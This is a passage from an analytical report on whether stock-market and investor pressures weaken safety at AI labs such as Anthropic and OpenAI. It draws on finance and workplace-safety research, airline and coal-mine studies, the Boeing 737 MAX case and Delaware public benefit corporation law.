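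By this measure, the cash from its IPO left Anthropic less exposed than OpenAI.

Catering means choosing company actions because investors currently overvalue them. Even a company with plenty of cash may start a bad project because the announcement will lift its share price. Polk and Sapienza (2009) tested this in *The Stock Market and Corporate Investment* by looking at companies whose reported profits were unusually high compared with the cash coming in, a sign that investors may be overvaluing them. These companies invested more than their opportunities and cash flow would predict. Companies that invested unusually heavily later had poor share returns, which suggests that some of the investment was wasteful.

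Both patterns were stronger in companies with heavy research spending and frequently traded shares. Anthropic spends heavily on research, and its first-day trading volume was about three-quarters of the number of shares sold in the IPO. Catering doesn't necessarily make a lab reckless, because its effect depends on what investors overvalue. If they are too enthusiastic about data centers, a manager who caters to them builds too many. If they welcome the announcement of a pause, the same manager has a reason to announce another, though perhaps not to do much safety work during it.

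### Why shareholders might want short-term managers

The managers Jensen describes harm their own shareholders, but *Executive Compensation and Short-Termist Behaviour in Speculative Markets* (Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong, 2006) showed how shareholders could knowingly choose such behavior. In its model, investors disagree about a company's value and can't easily bet against it. A buyer therefore gets both a claim on the company's profits and a chance to sell the share later to someone more optimistic.

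Suppose two groups of investors both expect a share to be worth $100. They know that the next piece of news will lead one group to value it at $120 and the other at $80, but they don't know which group will be which. Whoever owns the share at that point will either value it at $120 or be able to sell it for $120 to the group that does. So both groups will pay $120 today for a share they expect to be worth $100.

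Suppose a manager can switch to a flashier plan that lowers the expected value to $90 but leaves one group valuing the shares at $130 and the other at $50. The share price rises to $130. Current shareholders gain $10 from a plan that everyone agrees is worse, so they would be willing to tie the manager's pay to the short-term price. The people who bought at $130 bear the loss.

Investors can easily disagree about what an AI lab is worth. A plan to automate its own research might be worth trillions of dollars or end in disaster, while another month of testing gives optimists no reason to value the lab more highly. The small number of Anthropic shares on the market may also help optimists set the price, since most owners who would sell at $121 aren't yet allowed to.

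Two facts about Anthropic weaken the argument. Its founders control the general shareholder vote and plan to keep or give away most of their shares, so those who would gain most from a quick sale can't set managers' pay. Betting against the company is also fairly easy. *The "Jensen Effect"* (FitzGerald, 2026) describes traders using single-stock funds to do so in the company's first week of trading. Pessimists can then help set the price, which shrinks the extra $20 in the example.

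### Computing bills that don't shrink

A company with few fixed costs can shrug off a bad quarter. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion in the coming years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. How heavy that bill is depends almost entirely on growth:

| Revenue growth per quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Commitments due as a share of revenue |
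|---|---|---|
| None | $67 billion | 105% |
| 20% | $108 billion | 65% |
| 45% (the third-quarter rate) | $185 billion | 38% |

If a late model cuts sales by $5 billion, the computing bill stays the same and profit drops by nearly $5 billion. Anthropic's cash could cover the first year's bill more than three times over, so the shortfall needn't force any decision soon. But about $830 billion comes due later, and the cash would cover less than a third of that, so the rest has to come from sales growth or from investors and lenders.

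The share price affects how much of the company existing owners give up when Anthropic raises money. To raise $100 billion, Anthropic would have to sell about 830 million shares at $121 each, or 1.2 billion at $83, which is nearly 50% more.

Borrowing can become harder at the same time. On November 20, SpaceX shares fell back below their IPO price as bond buyers reportedly demanded a steep premium to finance the company's AI plans (Moadel 2026, *SpaceX Falls 5%, Breaks Below IPO Price*). Lenders had reportedly wanted to stop Elon Musk from launching into orbit the chips that served as collateral. Lenders can lose everything if a gamble fails but earn only interest if it succeeds, so they tend to be warier than shareholders. A lab that relied more on debt might face more pressure to avoid wild bets and to bring in cash every quarter.

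### When a high price favors caution

Money raised by selling overpriced shares can pay for safety as easily as for data centers. If Anthropic's shares were really worth $60 when it sold them for $83, new shareholders overpaid by about $32 billion of the roughly $117 billion that the company kept from the IPO and the private sale. Anthropic keeps that money even if the share price collapses. It could use the money to cover the cost of delays for years, though the overpricing doesn't require it to.

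There is some evidence that companies use high valuations to pursue ambitious research. *Misvaluation and Corporate Inventiveness* (Dong, Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2021) found that American companies with overvalued shares spent more on research and produced more original inventions. That is good news in most industries, but an AI lab's original invention might be either a safer way to train models or a more dangerous model.

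A high price also gives shareholders more to lose. If an accident would halve the value of a $2 trillion company, cutting the probability of that accident by 0.1 percentage points is worth $1 billion to them. At a $200 billion company, the same reduction is worth $100 million. Owners who thought this way would want Anthropic to spend far more on safety than it did as a small start-up.

This works less well for momentum investors. If the risk is spread evenly over five years, someone who holds the shares for six months bears only a tenth of it, unless other investors notice the danger and the share price falls sooner. It also works less well if managers privately expect the price to fall anyway, because an accident would then destroy value that they don't think the company really has.

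### How share prices have reacted to mistakes and pauses

Researchers normally test such claims with an event study, which compares a share's move after a piece of news with what the wider market would lead one to expect. Frontier labs offer few chances for this, because most were private until 2026 or belong to much larger companies. The moves below are raw price changes, so they are closer to anecdotes:

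| Event | Share price reaction | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023: Google's Bard chatbot makes a factual error in an advertisement | Alphabet down nearly 8% in a day | Microsoft had just announced a rival AI search product |
| November 2023: OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman | Microsoft down about 2%, then up about 2% the next trading day | Microsoft had offered Altman a job by then |
| February 2024: Google pauses Gemini's images of people after embarrassing results | Alphabet down about 4% on the following Monday | Investors may have disliked the mistake more than the pause |
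| November 2026: Anthropic delays training its next model | Anthropic up about 7% at the open and 16% by the close | Encryption rumors and a rebound already under way |

The falls in Alphabet's share price suggest that investors punish visible failures, at least when those failures make a company look behind its rivals. That gives labs a reason to test for embarrassing mistakes, but it has little bearing on rarer and worse dangers, which can go unnoticed in a model for months.

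Anthropic's training delay comes closest to showing how investors judge caution. On November 30, Amodei announced that training would start in January instead of November, or perhaps later if safety work went slowly. The shares opened about 7% higher (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026) and closed at $106.45, up almost 16% on the day (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

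The delay deserves little credit for the 7% jump. Rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption, which alarmed security experts but may also have impressed investors. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to their cryptographic findings. The stock had already gained more than 10% in the previous session, and it rose another 14% over the next three. When a stock swings this much, a 7% gain is hard to distinguish from its ordinary daily movement.

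The delay was also an easy kind of caution for investors to accept. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) pointed out that it didn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. Some investors may have taken it as a sign that the next model would be very powerful. Amodei's essay also asked for rules that would slow Anthropic's rivals, which would make waiting less of a disadvantage.

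Slow growth has had a clearer cost, though a modest one. Mowshowitz estimated that prediction markets lowered Anthropic's valuation by about 4% in October on news that quarterly revenue had grown "only" 45%, and thought the fall would have been larger if traders hadn't already known about the company's difficulties. At a valuation of $1 trillion, 4% is $40 billion, more than twice that quarter's revenue. Delaying a finished model that customers were waiting to buy would be cautious and would also slow growth, but no independent listed American lab has yet announced such a delay.

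## Do investor pressures reduce safety? Evidence from other industries

Companies seem to become less safe when money is short or an earnings target is close. In the main studies, injury or accident rates typically differed by 5–15%. This supports the fourth step of the argument about AI labs, that safety work is the kind of spending managers cut under pressure. But listing on a stock exchange doesn't reliably make companies more dangerous, and more patient shareholders wouldn't remove every cause of safety neglect.

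### Who pays for the accident

When myopic managers neglect safety, it hurts the company later. For example, they might skip maintenance at a factory to meet a quarterly target, then lose a month of production to a fire. In other cases, most of the cost is an externality. *Production and Externalities* (Chen and Wittry, 2026) gives the example of drug companies that market opioids aggressively, where addiction and overdoses can cost society far more than the companies will owe in court.

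To separate the two, imagine an owner who cares only about money, never sells, and owns nothing except one AI lab worth $100 billion. Because of limited liability, the owner can't lose more than that. Releasing a model without further testing would bring in an extra $1 billion, but it might cause an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The accident would bankrupt the lab. The owner would lose $100 billion, and other people would bear the remaining $900 billion.

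If the chance of the accident is 0.5%, the owner expects to lose $500 million and gain $1 billion, so the owner releases the model. Society expects to lose $5 billion for the same $1 billion gain. The owner has counted every dollar the company could ever lose, so the decision isn't myopic.

In general, this owner accepts any risk below

gain ÷ (what the company would have to pay, or its whole value if that is smaller),

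while society should accept only risks below the gain divided by the total damage. A six-month trader, who bears only a tenth of a hidden risk spread over five years, accepts ten times as much risk as the owner.

| Accident | Highest risk worth taking for society | For the patient owner | For the six-month trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion of damage | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| $20 billion of damage, all paid by the lab | 5% | 5% | 50% |

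Longer holding periods would solve the whole problem for the $20 billion accident but only half of it for the $1 trillion accident, where the patient owner would still accept ten times too much risk. Even for the smaller accident, they would solve the whole problem only if the lab had to pay for all the damage. If courts made it pay for a quarter, the patient owner would accept a 20% risk.

A higher valuation narrows the gap, although no valuation is high enough to cover human extinction. If the lab were worth $1 trillion, the patient owner would stop at 0.1%, just as society would. The victims still wouldn't get much compensation, because most of that $1 trillion is expected profits that the accident would wipe out.

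Shareholders can also be harmed by the companies they own. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* argues that small shareholders want a company to spend more on avoiding pollution than large ones do, because they give up less profit for the same clean air. If a delay reduced Anthropic's value by 1%, someone with $1,950 of its stock would lose about $20 and a founder with $20 billion would lose $200 million, but both would get the same reduction in the danger to their own lives. Spreading shares widely might therefore make a lab safer, provided that small shareholders vote and their votes count. At Anthropic, their votes mostly don't count.

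The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales predicted the reverse. In their model, a listed company undergoes an "amoral drift" because each of its many scattered shareholders feels so little responsibility (described in Shive and Forster, 2019, *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*). Theory doesn't settle which of these effects is larger.

### Injuries and crashes near a financial target

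eBay's share price once fell 22% after the company missed its earnings forecast by a single cent. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, asked whether workers get hurt when managers strain to avoid this. They combined injury records from American workplaces with analysts' forecasts for the companies that owned them, which gave 35,350 yearly observations on 868 companies from 2002 to 2011.

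About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that met or just beat the forecast, compared with one in 27 at other companies, according to OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts to Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety*. The gap was 5–15% after adjusting for other differences between the companies. Bad management doesn't explain the gap very well, because badly managed companies should often miss their forecasts, and the companies that missed had fewer injuries than those that just made it.

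Injuries were higher where these companies had cut discretionary spending and where each employee was producing more. Caskey and Ozel infer that the companies cut things like training and supervision, and that people worked faster or longer. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) adds that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionized industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. So earnings pressure does less damage when a company has to pay for injuries soon and visibly.

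Airlines show a similar pattern. Peter Madsen studied 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that accidents were most likely when an airline was very close to its profit goal. According to BYU, where Madsen taught, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% an airline ended up above or below its goal. The result held for both the 915 accidents and the 5,829 less serious incidents. Madsen thinks people take more risks when a goal is within reach, but he doesn't think managers consciously trade safety for profit.

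This explanation can also apply to companies that aren't publicly traded. Private airlines have profit goals too, and a private lab can put its staff under the same strain by setting an internal launch date.

Analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts have fewer injuries, and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. The effect was larger at companies with weak internal governance. Analysts write the forecasts that managers strain to meet, but they also ask difficult questions. This result is compatible with the earlier finding about companies close to their forecasts, because it concerns how many analysts follow a company rather than how close the company is to a target.

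### Companies short of cash

Safety work competes for money with everything else a company does. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) tested whether injuries rise when money is tight, using 43,721 yearly injury records from 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, injuries rose by 5.6% the following year. Future debt didn't predict current injuries, so the injuries probably didn't cause the borrowing.

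Debt might still go along with something else that makes work dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- A 2004 tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- The financial crisis hit companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due in 2008.
- Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to factories that weren't in the oil business but belonged to oil producers.

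These tests imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow lowers injury rates by about 8–12%. The oil test involved only 19 companies with oil interests, but the three events mostly affected different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all three results.

Cohn and Wardlaw also found that companies with an injury rate one standard deviation higher were worth 6.1% less. If the injuries caused even part of that difference, they harmed the companies as well as the workers, and patient owners with enough cash would have wanted more safety.

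Lenders can also make companies less safe. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that injuries rise after a company breaks the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more say over how it is run. This is relevant to Anthropic because it has a loan agreement with Broadcom.

But whether more money improves safety depends on where it comes from. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied American metal mines as world metal prices changed. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and safety violations rose too. The mine could afford more safety, but each hour spent on it now meant giving up ore that was worth more. Extra cash lowered injuries when it came without a rise in the ore's value.

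An AI boom combines the two. The cash from an IPO is like the windfall that made mines safer. Surging demand for a lab's models is like the higher metal price, because it raises the revenue the lab gives up when it uses chips for testing instead of serving customers. So a lab may be most tempted to cut back on testing when its sales are growing fastest, even if it has plenty of cash.

### Airline profits since 1990

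*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) followed 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. When an airline's operating profit margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, it had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The effect was larger when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so it is hard to attribute the result to some airlines having managers who were good at both profit and safety.

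The relationship was strongest for small airlines, and there was no clear effect for large ones. Rose suggests that regulators may supervise large airlines more closely, or that large airlines find it easier to raise money. The biggest AI labs also find it easy to raise money, at least for now, but they have no equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects airlines and certifies aircraft.

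Some later studies found that safety got worse as profits rose. Madsen's result could explain why the studies disagree. If risk peaks when an airline is at its profit goal, higher profits will be associated with less risk in a sample of airlines mostly above their goals, and with more risk in a sample mostly below.

Airlines also show that shareholders may bear little of an accident's cost. *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance* (Stamolampros, 2022) cites a 1980s study that estimated a crash costs an airline about 1% of its stock-market value, or $4.5 million on average. This is far less than the cost to society. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in 1979, other airlines that flew the same model gained market share. Stamolampros found that accidents and incidents increased across the American airline industry when fuel prices and interest rates rose, and attributed this more to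 managers' decisions than to stressed employees.

### Listed and private companies

If stock-market investors make managers careless, listed companies should be more dangerous than private ones. Three large comparisons give three different answers.

Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022) found the opposite in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, which compared injury rates at listed and private American companies. The raw averages, given in the appendix, were 7.9 injuries a year per 100 employees at listed companies and 8.4 at private ones. After adjustment for industry, state, size, debt and other differences, listed companies had about one fewer injury per 100 employees, a difference of roughly 12%.

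Liang and colleagues think the reason is closer scrutiny. Newspapers wrote more about safety problems at listed companies, and regulators made more unscheduled inspections of them and fined them more heavily. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at listed companies than at private ones. But the leading AI labs already attracted far more press attention before their listings than an ordinary private manufacturer does, so an IPO may add less scrutiny for them than it did for the companies in this study.

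Shive and Forster studied companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. They chose these emissions because nearly all the harm falls on others and cutting them often costs money. Independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less than comparable listed ones, and environmental regulators penalized them less often. But private companies owned by private equity firms emitted about as much as listed ones. Some of the independent companies were cooperatives owned by their customers, which might partly explain their better record.

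Because OpenAI and pre-IPO Anthropic had professional investors, they were closer to the private equity group than to a cooperative. On this evidence, going public would change little.

Listed companies whose share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news emitted more, which is consistent with short-term pressure from investors, while those with more mutual fund ownership emitted less. These are only correlations, but they suggest that some kinds of shareholder can raise emissions and others can lower them.

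Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, studied a risk closer to the one at an AI lab. They tracked American coal mines after a listed company bought them or their owner went public. Violations linked to unlikely accidents rose by nearly 57%, deaths increased fourfold relative to the sample average, and output per hour rose 13.2%. They found no sign that the mines took on the most probable dangers, and the new risks were mostly ones that managers could expect to take without an accident.

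The whole effect occurred in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry explain that when prices fall, shareholders can't tell whether weak results come from the market or from bad management, so managers are desperate to raise productivity. In a 2022 revision, they also report that safety suffered most where the previous private owner had been closer to the community.

The two workplace studies partly disagree because they measure different things. Journalists can report a crushed hand, and the employer has to pay compensation for it, but hardly anyone except an inspector notices when a mine becomes slightly more likely to explode. When the government moved inspection offices farther away, violations rose at listed mines but not at private ones. This suggests that listed companies can be safer than private ones on risks that outsiders monitor and more dangerous on risks they don't.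 That can't be the whole explanation, because deaths, which nobody overlooks, also rose in the mines.

Using emissions as the measure means studying a harm that companies face even less pressure to limit, because a ton of carbon dioxide has no identifiable victim who could sue or talk to a reporter.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that congressional investigators blamed production pressures, faulty design assumptions, concealment, conflicts of interest in certification, and Boeing's influence over the FAA.

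According to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*, Boeing cut costs and stuck to its schedule at the expense of public safety. The company assumed that pilots would cope if a flight-control system called MCAS malfunctioned, although it had withheld crucial information about the system from them. Boeing employees also did some of the certification work for the regulator.

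The official findings on the Boeing 737 MAX do not clearly show that shareholder pressure caused its safety problems, though commentators often treat the case as proof of what shareholders do to an engineering company. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, has a section on competitive pressure. Boeing was trying to keep up with Airbus, as it would have under any owners. A company with very patient shareholders could also make wrong assumptions about how pilots react.

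Shareholders also did badly. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*, puts Boeing's losses in the billions. More careful engineering would surely have been cheaper, so this looks more like myopia or bad judgement than a profitable decision to let others bear the risk. The timing fits myopia, since the FAA certified the plane in March 2017 and someone who bought Boeing shares that month and sold them a year later would have sold before either crash.

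Some shareholders sued Boeing's directors on the company's behalf. In 2021 a Delaware court let the lawsuit proceed because the shareholders had made a good enough case that the board had no proper system for hearing about airplane safety (Shearman, *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims*). The directors settled for $237.5 million (JD Supra, *Boeing’s Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*), so the court never held a trial on the allegations.

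The threat of such a lawsuit gives the directors of any Delaware company, including Anthropic, a reason to ask for safety reports. But the suit would recover only the company's losses, not those of outsiders. And a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt a lab would leave its shareholders with little reason to sue.

### How much of this applies to AI labs

Injuries are common enough to count, but crashes are much harder to study because they are rare. Rose's 30 years of data averaged only 0.165 fatal accidents per airline per year, too few to measure the effect on them precisely. An AI catastrophe of the kind that worries the labs hasn't happened, so nobody can estimate how its probability changes with a lab's shareholders or cash. Coal researchers avoided the problem of rare accidents by counting violations. The equivalent for AI would be a record of the tests that each lab skipped or shortened,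 which outsiders don't have.

If the percentages did carry over to AI labs, the effect of investor pressure would be small compared with the risk that already exists. Suppose a lab has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and investor pressure raises that chance by 12%, the gap that Caskey and Ozel report for injuries. The added risk is 0.12 percentage points, or an expected $1.2 billion a year. But the original 1% risk has an expected cost of $10 billion a year, and because a lab worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, other people would bear $9 billion of it. Better shareholders might remove the added $1.2 billion, but dealing with the $9 billion would take regulation, liability or managers who care about more than money.

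The coal mines are the best analogy for rare disasters, and they also show that it can take a disaster to change behavior. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* looked at mines in the same state as a recent disaster. In the second year afterward, their accident rates were 18–80% lower and their productivity was 11% lower. These mines could evidently have been safer all along if they had accepted lower productivity. The lost output was worth an estimated 2.5 times the safety gained, so the reaction may have been excessive by ordinary standards. An industry whose first disaster could be enormous can't rely on learning from disasters.

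Unlike mines, AI labs can sell some of their safety work. The usual example of safety raising profits is Alcoa, an aluminum company. Its chief executive, Paul O'Neill, set a goal of zero injuries. To reach it, managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process, which also cut costs and improved quality. Earnings per share rose more than 600% in six years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review (2024). Alcoa is famous because its approach worked, so the example shows only that safety and profit can rise together. A lab might manage something similar, since a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell.

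The airline industry is a reason not to rely too much on customers to make companies safer. Safety is arguably the most important quality of a flight, yet Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete on it openly. Passengers can't judge it for themselves. AI customers can spot everyday failures more easily. A bank, for example, will soon notice if a model invents account numbers. But it can't tell whether the model would help a stranger design a virus, and it has no commercial reason to pay extra for one that wouldn't.

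## Public benefit corporations: what the law requires and who can enforce it

Public benefit corporation (PBC) status lets an AI lab's directors put safety ahead of profit, but hardly anyone can make them do it. Anthropic has been a PBC since it was founded, and OpenAI's commercial company became one in October 2025. If investors press either lab to shorten its testing, the law doesn't require the directors to agree, though they are free to.

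Public benefit corporations are no longer unusual. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* counts nearly two dozen that trade on public markets or plan to soon. The Associated Press notes that the others are all far smaller than the two labs.

### The Delaware rules

Delaware, where many large American companies register, created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company whose charter names at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any good effect on people other than shareholders, including an artistic, religious or technological one. Anthropic's charter names the goal of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that it benefits humanity in the long run.

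The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. The code doesn't specify how much weight to give each. In the earlier example, shareholders could expect to gain $500 million if the lab released a model without further testing, and everyone else could expect to lose $4.5 billion. Directors would release the model if they counted a dollar of harm to outsiders as 10 cents, but not if they counted it as 12 cents. In either case, they would have done the balancing that the law requires.

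Courts will rarely second-guess the result. Directors meet their duty under the code if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and didn't choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning shares in the company doesn't normally count as a conflict by itself, so a founder with $20 billion of stock can vote to release the model and usually still count as disinterested.

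Directors who fail this test probably won't have to pay damages either. Delaware companies commonly have charter clauses that spare directors from paying damages for honest mistakes. The code keeps those clauses effective when a director fails to balance the required interests, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. In most cases, the most a careless board faces is a court order to stop or reconsider.

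At least every two years, a PBC must give shareholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, its standards for measuring progress, the relevant facts and its assessment of that progress. Because the board picks the objectives and standards, a lab could report how many charities use its models and leave out how many safety tests it cut short. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or get outside certification unless its charter or bylaws require it.

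Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and only if they own enough stock, alone or together. They need at least 2% of the shares at a private PBC, or the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth at a listed one. Ordinary corporations have no such minimum, according to the open casebook site H2O.

Anthropic's IPO therefore greatly widened the group of shareholders who could sue its board. At the May valuation of $965 billion, plaintiffs needed 2% of the company, or about $19 billion of stock, which only the largest holders could have reached alone. After the IPO they needed only $2 million of stock, or about 16,500 shares at the December 3 price of $121. A thousand small investors with $2,000 of stock each could meet that threshold together, and so could a well-funded campaign group. OpenAI is still private, so at the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking, plaintiffs would need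 $25 billion of stock.

### Easier to join and easier to leave

In 2020 Delaware made it easier for companies to adopt or drop PBC status. Before that change, the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) required two-thirds of the votes to convert in either direction, though becoming a PBC had originally taken 90%. Some shareholders who objected could also have a court set a fair price for their shares and make the company buy them out.

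A company can now convert through an ordinary charter amendment, which generally requires the board's approval and a majority of the votes. At Anthropic, the founders' narrow voting majority would be enough under the new rule but not under the old one, so Delaware's rules alone no longer give the other shareholders a veto. However, the founders' special share might not count the same way in this vote, and Anthropic's trust may have a say.

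The 2020 amendments also made directors harder to challenge. They specified that owning shares doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest. They also extended the ownership threshold to all suits over balancing. It had covered only derivative suits, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf.

### How an ordinary corporation differs

Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must try to increase its long-term value for shareholders, and can consider workers or the public only as a means to that end (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). But Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that the fear of shareholder lawsuits is largely overstated, because directors can usually defend safety spending as good for the company in the long run, and courts rarely question them.

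An ordinary corporation's board gets into legal trouble mainly when it admits to putting other goals ahead of shareholder value. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a defense that Craigslist's founders had set up against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's community-minded culture. The court reasoned that directors of a for-profit corporation can't openly adopt a policy of not maximizing its value for shareholders. A PBC's directors can admit that a decision will cost shareholders money and that they made it for the public.

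Public benefit corporations (PBCs) differ most from ordinary corporations when someone buys control of the company. Under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case, an ordinary corporation's directors must then seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders. Suppose one bidder offers $1 trillion for a lab and would keep its safety team, while another offers $1.2 trillion and would dismiss the team. If both offers are equally certain to go through, an ordinary corporation's directors must take the higher one, while a PBC's directors may take either.

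Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so high that the directors would have breached their duties by turning it down, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company.

The first written court decision on PBC directors' duties in such a sale came in July 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that helps international students pay for their education. MPower was short of cash, and a committee of independent directors approved a deal that let two existing lenders raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. According to the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026), other shareholders sued, alleging that the committee had passed up alternatives worth more to them. Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed the suit and held that PBC directors don't have to get the highest price.

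Greco and Guarnera note that the court left open whether judges should examine a PBC's sale of control more closely than its other decisions. The court didn't need to decide this because the shareholders accepted that the committee was independent and complained only about the money, not about how the committee had balanced the other two interests.

The ruling favors PBC boards, but it has a drawback for anyone relying on the PBC form to make AI safer. The directors it protected had handed control to lenders to solve a cash problem, and the same protection could cover a lab's directors who gave a chip supplier more power in return for computing capacity. The ruling also didn't address what happens when shareholders accuse a PBC of doing too little for the public.

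### Two lawsuits a lab might face

Suppose a listed PBC has a finished model that would bring in $5 billion next quarter. Its directors read a worrying test report and postpone the release by six months, and the share price drops 10%. A shareholder with $2 million of stock can sue but has very little chance of winning, because the directors read the evidence, had no conflict of interest, and made a decision that a sensible person could agree with.

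The suit would probably fail at an ordinary corporation too, though the directors there would have to explain how the delay protects long-term value. Shareholders of either kind of company would have a better case if the company had told them the release was on schedule when it knew otherwise, because federal law forbids misleading investors. Without such a misstatement, they would do better to sell their shares or vote against the directors, both of which they can still do at a PBC.

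Now suppose the directors read the same report, discuss it for an afternoon and release the model anyway. A member of the public who fears a catastrophe can't sue them under PBC law, because directors owe no duty under the code to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. The shareholder with $2 million of stock can ask a court to block the release but will probably lose, because the directors were informed and weighed the risk.

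That shareholder would have a fair chance only if the board had never asked for the test results, or if a director had a personal conflict, such as a large bonus for launching on time. The shareholder would also have to learn about the report before the release. Wachtell Lipton advises PBC directors to keep a clear record that they considered the relevant interests, which would help them defend either decision.

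If the model then caused a disaster, victims could sue the company under ordinary liability law, and shareholders could sue the directors for failing to oversee safety, as Boeing's did after the 737 MAX crashes. Both kinds of suit would also be possible if the lab were an ordinary corporation. These predictions rest on the wording of the code and a single ruling, so a court could decide otherwise. As the law stands, PBC status makes it a little easier for a board to be cautious but barely restrains it from being reckless.

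A state attorney general can go to court on behalf of the public to protect a charity's purpose, but PBCs have no such public enforcer. Not For Private Gain warned in *An Open Letter* (2025) that OpenAI's original restructuring plan would end attorneys general's power to protect the company's purpose, and OpenAI later kept its nonprofit in control. But Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?*, thinks attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits.

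### B Corps and mission statements

People often confuse PBCs with B Corps. A company becomes a PBC by filing the right charter with the state, and nobody checks its conduct. A B Corp is a company that B Lab, a nonprofit, has certified against its standards in areas such as working conditions and environmental impact. B Lab can withdraw the certification. It also generally expects certified companies to adopt a legal form that protects interests other than shareholders', so many companies are both.

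A written mission has less force than either. Google put the motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto wasn't legally binding. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise to benefit humanity in very similar terms. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary for-profit corporation, so its directors have no duty to balance that promise against profit.

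### Four companies that changed course

| Company | Legal form | Who pressed for change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etsy, 2017 | Ordinary corporation with a B Corp certificate | An activist hedge fund, as other large investors bought in | New chief executive, heavy job cuts, certificate lapsed |
| Danone, 2021 | French "company with a mission" | Two investment firms | The board removed its chairman and chief executive |
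| Veeva, 2021 | Ordinary corporation, then PBC | Its own management | Shareholders approved the new form |
| xAI, 2024 | Nevada benefit corporation, then ordinary corporation | Nobody, as far as outsiders know | The company dropped the status without announcing it |

Etsy, an online market for handmade goods, went public in 2015, and two years later its shares were well below their offer price. The hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of the company, demanded lower costs and asked the board to consider a sale. Etsy replaced its chief executive in May 2017 and cut more than a fifth of its staff that year. To stay certified as a B Corp, it would have had to become a PBC, which then required a two-thirds shareholder vote, and it let the certification lapse instead.

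Etsy's share price was several times higher two years later, so the investors may have been right about the business. But the certificate did not slow them. The case can't show whether PBC status would have slowed them, because Etsy was never a PBC.

Danone, the French food company, had stronger legal protection. At its annual meeting in June 2020, shareholders voted, with over 99% of votes in favor, to make it an *entreprise à mission*. A company with this French legal status writes social and environmental goals into its statutes, and an independent body checks its progress. Danone's chairman and chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, had championed the change.

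Danone's shares lagged those of Nestlé and Unilever, and by November 2020 Faber was planning up to 2,000 job cuts. Bluebell Capital, a small activist fund, complained that Faber had failed to balance shareholders' returns with sustainability. Artisan Partners, a larger shareholder, also wanted new leadership. The board removed Faber in March 2021, nine months after the vote.

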